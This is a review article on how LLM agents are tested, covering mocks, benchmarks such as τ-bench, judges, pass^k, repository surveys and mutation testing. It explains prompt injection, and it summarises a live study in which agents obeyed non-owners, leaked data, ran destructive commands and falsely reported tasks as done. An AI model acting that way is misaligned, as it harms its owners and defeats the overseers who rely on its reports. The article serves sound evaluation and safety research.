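# Validation gaps in LLM-based agent systems: stress tests, fault injection, real trajectories and judge quality

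## What is tested in an agent system, and how

An agent based on a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write code, research questions and deal with customers, often with no person checking each step, so the agents need to be tested beforehand. Developers have mostly borrowed their methods from ordinary software testing: they run the system on a chosen input, compare the result with the expected one, and release the system if the two match. Passing such a test is decent evidence that ordinary software will work on the next run, but it is weaker evidence for an agent, and how much weaker depends partly on which components were real rather than simulated during the test.

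### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools, which look up an order, fetch the refund policy and issue a refund. The policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, permits refunds only to the original payment method, and requires the customer's explicit agreement before the agent issues a refund. Real test policies are longer. The retail policy of the τ-bench benchmark, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and transfer requests it cannot handle to a human.

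A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. Ordinary code sends the model its instructions, a description of the three tools and the customer's message. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the order lookup and an order number. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the surrounding code reads the call, runs the matching function and adds the result to the conversation. After receiving the order details, the model requests the policy, compares the dates, asks the customer to confirm, calls the refund tool and writes a closing message.

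The scaffold is all the ordinary software around the model: prompts, loop, tool interfaces, retries and memory. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) calls it the harness and singles out the scaffold code whose data or control flow depends on the model's output. In the refund agent, that includes the lines that read the tool's name, convert the refund amount into a number and choose what to run next, but not code that only loads a settings file at startup.

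A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A real trajectory comes from the model actually running in the system. Developers short of test material also write trajectories by hand or have another model write them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, the refund agent's message "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether the agent checked the policy or skipped it.

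### The usual layers of testing

Teams that build conventional software arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many small, fast tests at the bottom and a few slow tests of the whole system at the top. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) adapts the pyramid to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. A release moves up a level only after it has passed everything below. The levels differ mainly in how much of the system is real. Mocks usually replace the parts that are not. A mock is a scripted stand-in for a model, tool or service that returns a prepared response.

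| Test | Model | Tools | Customer | What decides pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Mock | Mock, or one real function | None | Fixed check in code |
| Integration test | Real | Mocks | Prepared messages | Check of the tool calls |
| One end-to-end scenario | Real | Real, in a test copy of the shop | Prepared messages | Reference run, database check or judge |
| Benchmark | Real | Working code on invented data | Often a simulated user | Often a database comparison |

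In a unit test with a mocked model, the mock might return a call to the refund tool for $35, and the test checks that the refund function received exactly $35 and the right order number. A second mock returns the amount as the word "thirty-five", or names a tool that does not exist, and the test checks that the scaffold rejects the call. Such tests finish almost instantly, cost nothing in model fees and give the same result every time. They suit the deterministic parts of the scaffold, such as parsing, permission checks and retry limits. These parts are worth testing because, as *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) points out, many agent failures still begin as ordinary bugs, such as a wrongly parsed tool argument. However, a mock returns only the replies its author thought of, so these tests don't reveal what else the real model might write in place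 of the amount.

Integration tests with mocked tools use a real model. For example, the order lookup returns a prepared order that is 45 days old, and the test checks that no refund call follows. This is a good way to test decisions in situations that are hard to stage. For an agent that diagnoses cloud outages, Kohl and colleagues script the tool results instead of breaking a real account, then check the trajectory to see whether the agent found the planted cause. They also send the same request in several languages and check for the same tool call, so they don't have to grade the wording of each answer. Some of their integration tests mock the model instead, to steer a conversation to a chosen point. They warn that a test that mocks every component provides little evidence about integration.

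An end-to-end test runs the whole system on a task and checks the result. It is good at exposing broken connections, such as wrong credentials, mismatched message formats or a refund that never reaches the database. *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit, builds one for an agent much like the one above. The developer chats with the agent until a conversation goes well, saves it as the "golden" reference and later replays the customer's message. The run passes if its tool calls match the reference to at least 80% and its answer shares enough words with the saved answer. According to the tutorial, comparing runs with the saved trajectory will expose an agent that stops checking eligibility before it refunds. But the saved example contains only two calls, one for the purchase history and one for the refund, so an agent that never checks eligibility would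 pass unless the refund tool does so internally.

Benchmarks replace the single scenario with a fixed set of tasks and report the share solved. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail tasks on an invented database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the customer, receives a hidden instruction about who it is and what it wants. When the conversation ends, a program computes the score

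r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Everything else scores 0. This makes for a fair comparison between models, since all of them face the same tasks and nobody's opinion enters the score. The objectivity has a price. Yao and colleagues reworked each instruction until it allowed only one correct end state, which removes requests that could reasonably end in two ways. They also acknowledge that r = 1 may not be sufficient for success: an agent that issues the return without the customer's yes breaks the policy and leaves exactly the same database behind.

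A judge, which is a language model that reads a finished trajectory and scores it, usually against written criteria, can fill some of that gap. Developers can add one to any test that produces a trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a refund test that combines several checks. Code checks that the refund exists, the agent verified the customer's identity and the amount was at most $100. The judge decides whether the agent explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had fetched. Judges cope well with varied wording, whereas a word-overlap score would mark down "money returned" because the reference uses "refunded". However, judges vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Later sections cover the evidence on how often they err.

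### Why one passed test says less about an agent

Testing does not prove that software is free of errors. With a conventional program, though, an engineer can assume that the same input will give the same output until someone changes the code or its environment, and that similar inputs will mostly take the same path through the code. Both assumptions are less reliable for agents.

Models usually choose their words by random sampling, so identical requests can produce different tool calls. An agent that fails three refund requests in ten still passes a single-run test seven times out of ten. Google's ADK tutorial tells developers that a replay of a freshly saved conversation should pass and that a failure means the agent is non-deterministic, but a pass does not show that the agent is deterministic. *Why evaluate agents*, from the ADK documentation, concludes that fixed pass/fail checks are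 often unsuitable for agents. That seems too strong for a question like whether $35 reached the right account, but because runs vary, the result of one such check cannot be treated as an estimate of the success rate.

An early error can also affect later steps, because each step takes the earlier ones as input. An agent that picks the wrong order at the start may then apply the policy correctly to that order. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and each goes right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the whole run succeeds about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes recover, and sometimes one mistake makes the next likelier, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Testing each step from a clean starting point misses the muddled states that an agent's own errors can create.

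The range of possible inputs also makes agents harder to test. A web form for refunds has an order field and a reason field, and a tester can list the ways to fill them in wrongly. A chat window accepts any text, including two requests at once, a change of mind halfway through, or an order number from another shop. Test suites for conventional code have measures of thoroughness, such as the share of lines they execute, but Huo and colleagues note that no accepted equivalent exists for agents. Tests can execute every line of the refund agent's scaffold and still cover only a small fraction of what customers will write.

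An agent can fail while still writing fluent replies, whereas a conventional program often fails visibly, with a crash or an error code. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a conversation from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer wants the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet to go to a credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile, and the agent has just read the order record, which shows payment by gift card. The agent still replies that it will refund the Mastercard ending in 2732, and nothing in its wording suggests a problem. The software may not block the refund either. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) stresses that a backend operation can be technically available and still wrong under the policy.

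Finally, behaviour can change while the code stays the same. If the shop moves to a new version of the model, every unit test with a mocked model will still pass, because those tests never call the model. In *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, Li and Storhaug (2026) list the model version, the prompt and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) among the things that can shift an evaluation's result. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that changing the model, the prompt or a tool requires retesting whatever the change affects.

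### Judges, overseers and the oracle problem

Testing an agent requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a run passed, such as a database comparison, a human expert or a judge. For many programs, nobody can easily know the right answer in advance. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) traces it back to work from before language models were widely used. The problem is worse for agents because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", as Huo and colleagues put it. Many different conversations are acceptable, and the oracle has to accept them all while still catching the bad ones. One response is to judge several runs together. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) distinguishes an atomic oracle, which gives a verdict on a single execution, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts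 on several. Aggregation helps with random variation but does not correct a criterion that is wrong every time.

Developers disagree about whether an oracle should check the agent's path or only the result. Google's tutorial compares the sequence of tool calls, partly to catch what it calls a "lucky hallucination", such as a correct refund amount that the agent guessed rather than looked up. Anthropic generally prefers to grade the result, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee, which makes tests that require an exact sequence brittle. But grading the result can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench where its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better, and failed the test as written. For refunds, it seems workable to require the steps that the policy itself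 demands, such as identity and confirmation, and leave the rest of the route free.

A judge evaluates an agent's work afterwards, while an overseer is a person or model that watches the work and can flag or stop it. In the refund conversation, the overseer sees the refund call before it takes effect, without knowing how the conversation will end. The judge reads the whole conversation after the money has gone. Pan and colleagues want every action with outside consequences to pass through a control that the agent cannot disable, with fixed rules for clear violations and a monitor for sequences of steps that look harmless one at a time. A judge that accepts a bad run inflates the reported success rate, while an overseer that misses one lets the shop pay out, and an overseer that raises false alarms keeps honest customers waiting. A model's accuracy as a judge is therefore weak evidence that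 it will make a good overseer.

### Four questions for the evidence

When a developer reports that the refund agent passed its tests, four questions remain. The first is whether the agent would succeed every time on the same task. A single run cannot show this, and neither can an average over many tasks, if the shop needs the same request to work every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k independent runs of a task succeed.

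Some tests check whether an agent still succeeds when faults occur. A mocked order lookup responds promptly and correctly unless its author scripts something else, but a real one sometimes times out or returns only part of a record. A stress test deliberately makes conditions harder than normal. Fault injection is a stress test that introduces a controlled error into the running system. Chaos engineering uses realistic faults, ideally in or near production, to test a stated hypothesis about the system's normal behavior.

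Test results may not carry over to real users and real model output, because mocks, invented orders and simulated customers are all built on someone's guesses about real conditions. Anthropic lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match actual usage.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests the scorer of a benchmark that works out the correct end state by replaying a reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. Running more agents through the benchmark does not test the scorer, because the scorer would have to detect its own defects. The study instead plants defects in the scorer and checks whether the scorer detects them, with the unmodified scorer as the control.

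## What code repositories and incident reports show

Outsiders can learn how a company tests its agents from the tests it publishes with its code, or from reports of failures in its deployed agents. Public repositories cover many projects but contain only what developers chose to share. Incident reports describe real systems, but they exist only for failures that someone noticed and reported.

### Which tests projects publish

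Researchers at York University and Polytechnique Montréal reviewed 157 open-source agent projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (September 2026). They found projects mainly through keyword searches on the code-hosting site GitHub, which returned 5,852 hits before they removed duplicates and unsuitable projects. To be included, a project needed at least 100 stars (roughly, bookmarks from other users) in May 2026, a connection to a language model, runnable code, and some way for the model to act, such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half of the 157 are coding agents, so the results apply better to those than to customer-service agents like the refund example.

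The researchers coded each repository on four layers. Execution surfaces are the routes through which an agent can act, such as a command line, a browser or an outside service. Safeguards are the controls on those routes. Testing artefacts include tests, benchmarks and evaluation scripts. Risk scenarios are paths along which an agent could reach something sensitive, for example when a stored password travels through a tool into a log file. Every label had to point to something a reader can open in the repository.

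In 148 of the projects, the model can choose commands that run on the host computer. Reviewers found an approval or authorisation step in 137 of these, but a sandbox, which confines commands to a restricted environment, in only 103. 152 projects offer several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route may not cover the others. The refund shop would have this problem if its agent required confirmation in the chat window but not when the same request arrived through the shop's mobile app.

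The testing layer bears most directly on validation. A project can count in more than one row.

| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) | A coding agent cleans up old sandboxes correctly |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | A browser agent cannot open a prohibited website |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like paths | 78 (49.7%) | The model chooses the expected sequence of tools |
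| Prompt-injection or adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) | The scaffold rejects file paths that contain line breaks |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. A customer of the refund shop could try this by hiding instructions to the agent in a product review.

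The 5.1% is low, but it counts files, and a file may not directly test what it appears to test. The example in the last row is from a project that tests whether prompts begin with a fixed header, whether the parts of a prompt stay in order, and whether the scaffold rejects malformed file paths. These checks don't need a model, so a project could pass all of them and still use a model that follows instructions from a hostile web page.

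The count could also be too low. The researchers used automated search and language-model summaries to find candidate files, then verified them by hand, so any test the search missed would be counted as absent. They did not compute how often reviewers agreed. The method also can't detect companies' private tests, and the set includes OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, whose makers presumably test far more internally than they publish.

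*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* also reports that 97.8% of the projects with a matching risk lack adversarial tests. This percentage matches 44 of the 45 projects in which reviewers recorded a path from untrusted content to an action. If those are the projects it describes, only one of the eight projects with adversarial tests is among them. Yet 119 projects let the agent operate a browser, which presumably exposes the model to untrusted text, so the count of 45 seems to depend a lot on what reviewers happened to record. The 97.8% is therefore better read as the share of flagged projects without adversarial tests than as a rate for all agents exposed to prompt injection.

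The study's labels record visible mechanisms and testing intent, and its risk scenarios are candidates for review rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The study recommends that every high-authority route have a test that fails when someone removes the required control. It did not remove any controls itself, so it does not show whether the 60.5% of projects with security tests meet that standard.

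### What the tests check

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that the York and Montréal researchers cite, looked at individual test functions instead of whole projects. Hasan, Li and colleagues collected 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and 110,891 from 439 applications that use them. They then drew random samples of 377 and 382, respectively, and classified what each sampled function checked.

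Only 18 of the framework tests and 19 of the application tests targeted the language model, about 5% in each group. Around 1% targeted prompts, while 112 framework tests and 149 application tests targeted tools, parsers, databases and similar components. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 24–30% of the testing effort in ordinary machine-learning projects goes to the model.

They consider the lack of prompt tests the more serious gap, because a model update can break a prompt. In their invented example, a smart-home agent turns on the lights when a user says it is too dark to read, but after an unannounced model update it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on. Both responses are reasonable, and no test of the lighting tool would detect the difference.

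Developers have a good reason to test the deterministic parts first, because a failure there usually means somebody broke something. Tests that use a judge also cost more. Hasan and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when the judge is a top reasoning model. Only 1.1% of the application tests used DeepEval, a library for such tests, and none of the framework tests did.

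The 5% is also a poor measure of how much testing the model receives. Each function counts once, whether it runs an agent on 500 tasks or checks that a date parses correctly. The study included only functions and files whose names begin with "test_", so it missed evaluation scripts with other names. This probably explains part of the contrast with the later survey, where about half the projects had some kind of evaluation or benchmark. The rest may arise because the study counted test functions while the survey counted projects, so a project with one evaluation and 999 parser tests would look very different in the two.

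Ten applications contained about 70% of the application tests, and the researchers sampled from each repository in proportion to its number of tests, so the application figures mostly describe those ten repositories. The raters also agreed only moderately at first about what a test was checking (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although it would take a lot of misclassification to turn 5% into 25%.

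After removing duplicates, single-contributor projects and short-lived or inactive repositories, the researchers had 1,144 applications left. Only 439 of them, or 38%, had at least two test files with the standard name, and the study's percentages describe just that group. The 87.3% in the later survey is based on projects with at least 100 stars and a looser definition of a test. Less popular agents may well have far fewer tests, though some of the excluded repositories could name their test files differently.

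### Whether the tests would notice a fault

Unlike the two surveys, Xiong and colleagues ran the tests, for ten agents with at least 10,000 stars each, and used mutation testing to see which faults the tests could detect. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to the program, such as turning "more than 30 days" into "fewer than 30 days", and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the suite has missed the fault. Xiong and colleagues planted these faults only in the scaffold code that depends on the model's output.

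On average, the projects' own tests caught 33.6% of the planted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. Some planted changes make no practical difference to a program, so even an excellent test suite wouldn't catch 100%, but that doesn't easily explain the spread between projects. The tests for RD-Agent, a research agent, caught 3.6%, while those for Kimi Code, a coding agent, caught 70.9%.

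The number of tests does not explain the spread either. Aider and PR-Agent are both Python coding tools of about 20,000 lines, and each has just under 500 tests. Aider's tests caught 35% of the faults and PR-Agent's caught 17%, a difference that a survey of visible tests would not show.

Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to shared helper code that builds realistic mock replies and tool results, which makes unusual situations easy to test. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also uses many mocks, but its developers assemble them case by case, and its tests caught 53%. The explanation is plausible, but Xiong and colleagues based it on inspecting the two projects and did not test it by changing one project's helpers.

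They also sampled 700 decision points in the scaffold code and found that half were never reached by tests. Coverage was particularly poor for error recovery, the code that has to work when the refund agent's order lookup times out. Tests exercised every outcome at only 9 of its 51 decision points.

The untested code contains real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator for scaffolds and used it to find 122 bugs in the latest versions of the ten agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by publication. All of this evidence concerns the scaffold, so a test suite that caught every planted fault might still not show whether the model follows the refund policy.

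### What military testing documents assume

Armed forces publish little of their code, but they do publish testing guidance. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also conducted a dozen interviews with people working in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. For each practice, they asked which assumptions about the system under test it relies on.

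They arrived at eight assumptions, including that testers can define the system's possible inputs in advance, that its behaviour is repeatable, that old evidence remains valid, and that evidence about the parts still holds when the parts work together. They argue that agents weaken all eight. In one of their scenarios, a planning agent remembers earlier sessions and hands tasks to three other agents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each of the three could return a sound plan that conflicts with the other two. The planner's memory also grows, so the agent an officer uses in August differs from the one testers examined in July, even if nobody has changed the software.

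Richard and colleagues say the weak point is the reasoning that connects a test to a claim about the system in use. A team can complete every required test and still have little reason to think the results apply in the field. The repository surveys have a similar problem, because a visible security test satisfies a checklist whether or not it covers the route an attacker would take.

Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on existing methods from descriptions of the methods and of agents, without testing any agent. A growing memory can almost certainly change an agent's behaviour, but whether the behaviour changes enough in a month to invalidate a test has to be measured. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps, so they present their findings as statements about the public record.

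One proposal is to make narrower claims and state when they expire. For instance, a team might claim that its planning agent works for one type of mission, with a fixed set of tools and a measured amount of variation between runs, until the agent's memory or tools change. This seems more useful than a general promise of "rigorous testing", which the US Department of War made when it launched a network of battle-management agents in June 2026.

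### Agents with live accounts

Documents and code show what developers planned for, while *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports how agents behaved when given real resources. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment with persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access, file systems and a command line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

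The resulting paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used resources without limit. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and one type of failure gave an outsider partial control of a system. Shapira and colleagues also report some failed attacks, which makes the collection less one-sided than a list of successful attacks.

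Several of these failures could not occur in the tests that developers usually write. If a test has only one simulated customer, no stranger can give the agent orders, and if it has only one agent, bad behavior can't spread to another. These tests would keep passing however many times they were run, and developers would see the failures only if they added a second person or a second agent.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state contradicted the report. In the refund shop, the agent would tell the customer that the money is on its way while the database contains no refund. A mocked refund tool that always returns "success" would hide the discrepancy, and a judge that reads only the conversation might also miss it. A database comparison like the one in τ-bench would catch it.

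The study shows that these failures happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they happen, because the researchers chose the eleven cases as representative examples and some participants were trying to cause trouble. A shop whose customers are mostly honest would presumably see fewer such failures per conversation, but it would also have many more conversations.

### When the evaluation itself fails

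In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes. The incidents involved cyber capabilities, and Richard and colleagues cite them as symptoms of testing that remains largely ad hoc. Developers often test cyber skills by having agents attack practice targets, which is safe only if the agents cannot reach anything else.

Even an ordinary test can do damage if its environment is set up wrongly. If someone connects the test copy of the refund shop to the real payment account, each end-to-end test pays out real money. Tests of the agent won't find this mistake, because the agent is behaving as intended. The team has to test the environment separately, for example by trying a harmless outside connection before each run and confirming that it fails. This check covers only the routes its author thought of, so the team also needs monitoring to detect unexpected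 connections during the run.

### From an incident to a missing test

An incident proves that a failure got past the existing checks. To show that a test proposed afterward would have stopped the failure, someone needs to recreate the original fault and run that test against it.

Xiong and colleagues tried something close to this with 250 historical bugs in agent scaffolds. Tests from their specialised generator detected 43 of the bugs, and those from the best competing method detected 2. So even tests aimed at the code developers had neglected missed about five in six known bugs. Developers might write better tests than the generator, especially after reading a bug report, but they wouldn't have had one before the incident. When a project fails in an area where its tests had a gap, it therefore seems wrong to assume that filling the gap would have prevented the failure.

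Incident counts also lack a denominator, so they can't be converted into failure rates. Three failures would be a rate of 1% if there were 300 evaluations, or one in a million if there were 3 million. The number of incidents is uncertain too, because some failures go unnoticed and some organisations don't publish the ones they find, so a company that searches its old logs and reports what it finds can look worse than one that never searches.

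Repositories, by contrast, provide a denominator, such as 157 projects, but no record of which agents later failed. Researchers could try to combine the two sources by following projects with and without adversarial tests and counting their failures. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because popular projects probably have more tests, more users and more people looking for bugs. They could easily report more failures than obscure projects even if their tests worked well.

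## Repeated and varied runs compared with a single passing run

To find out how often an agent fails at a particular task, someone has to run it on that task many times and count the failures. Repositories and incident reports don't show this rate.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the refund agent handles the broken headphones correctly in its only test. An agent with a failure rate of p passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a tester can exclude every failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, which means every rate above

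1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A single passing run excludes only failure rates above 95%, so the agent could still be getting nine refunds in ten wrong. Twenty passing runs with no failures exclude rates above about 14%, and it takes about 300 to exclude rates above 1%. If one of the 20 runs fails, the results exclude only rates above about 22%.

The runs have to be independent for this to work. If the scaffold stores the model's first reply and reuses it, 300 runs contain no more information than one.

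The bounds also hold only for the scenario that the tester sampled. Success on 300 headphone refunds is no evidence that the agent can refund a tablet bought with a gift card. If the tester instead draws 300 different requests at random from the shop's past conversations and the agent handles them all correctly, its failure rate across that mix of requests is probably below 1%. However, the test could still miss a type of request that makes up 0.5% of the traffic and fails every time, because there is about a 22% chance that the sample contains none of them.

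### Averages and pass^k

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Research on code generation also uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a shop can't issue a refund several times and keep the best result. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, with τ-bench.

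If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then pass^k for that task is p^k. Nobody knows p, though, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives an answer that is too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead count groups of runs. For c successes in n recorded runs, their estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the denominator counts all groups of k runs. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. On the same eight runs pass@4 is 100%, because there are only two failures and every group of four must include a success.

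Eight runs are too few to estimate pass^4 precisely for a single task. One fewer success would have given 7%, and one more would have given 50%. The estimate becomes useful when a team averages it over many tasks.

The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^4, which also depends on how successes are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the other half. Its average pass@1 is 75%, and 0.75^4 is 32%, but its true pass^4 is 53%, because the first half contributes 50 points and the second about 3. An agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, and its pass^4 is 75%. The shop could manage that agent fairly easily by sending the requests it never solves to a person. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task would be harder to manage, because there is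 no type of request the shop can safely leave to it.

In Yao and colleagues' 2024 results, which are now mainly of historical interest, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had solved every task 61% of the time, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a retail success rate of 79% for GPT-5 and a pass^4 of 58%. The simulated customer words its messages differently in each run, so these figures reflect variation in the customer as well as the agent.

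### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs can show more than whether an agent succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, ICML 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm it does.

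The team divided the dimensions into twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the task's observed success rate |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
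| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
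| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
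| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

The outcome consistency formula gives a score of 1 to a task that succeeds in all five runs and also to one that fails in all five, while a task that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues scored tasks this way because they wanted to separate reliability from ability. This helps with diagnosis, but pass^k is probably more useful to a team deciding whether to launch an agent. The formula also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

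The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. They calculate safety separately by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1.

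Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate random sampling. Runs still differed, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changes in server load. Developers therefore can't assume that one run is enough, even at temperature zero.

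Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, even though accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

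To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. For most models on τ-bench, using these scores to decide which refund conversations to send to a human would have worked about as well as picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

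Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a particular concern for refund agents. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these results depend on its accuracy.

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to tool faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because few faults may have reached the agents. Rabanser and colleagues triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each faulted call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so about 2% of calls would reach the agent as faults. An agent that makes eight calls would then encounter a fault in roughly one run in six. In the paper's description, the agent does the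 retrying, so the actual test may have been harsher than the pseudocode implies. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice.

They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have given quite different results. The overall score depends on debatable choices too. An agent that checks the policy before the order in one run and after it in another loses points for consistency, although the customer would see no difference. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the action metrics where variety is welcome. Their main finding doesn't depend on those metrics, because outcome consistency was low on its own.

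Rabanser and colleagues argue that below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This seems right, and it is also why an average of 75% does not determine pass^4. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, which is the basis for the objection that reliability will take care of itself as models improve. It is less clear how quickly reliability will catch up, since the study covers no model newer than May 2026.

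### Rewording the request

Repeating a request shows how much the agent varies when the wording stays fixed, but customers word their refund requests differently. Metamorphic testing, a method from conventional software testing, can cover some of this variety without a known right answer. The tester checks how two outputs relate instead of checking each one separately. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that a program returns the same value for x and for 180° − x.

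For the refund agent, the relation is that two requests with the same meaning must lead to the same end state. The tester runs the original request, saves the resulting database, restores the starting data and runs a reworded request. The agent's messages may differ, but the two resulting databases should match except for details such as timestamps. Kohl and colleagues used the same principle when they sent a request in several languages and checked for the same tool call.

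A mismatch may come from the agent's normal variation between runs rather than from the new wording. Suppose the original request succeeds in five runs out of five and the reworded one in three out of five. If the wording made no difference, both failures would occur in the reworded runs 22% of the time. Metamorphic tests of agents therefore need repeated runs of each version.

To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a fixed set of airline tools limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different search. Their metric compares average accuracy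 before and after rewording, so an agent that starts failing ten tasks and starts passing ten others would get a perfect score. Comparing end states task by task would reveal the change.

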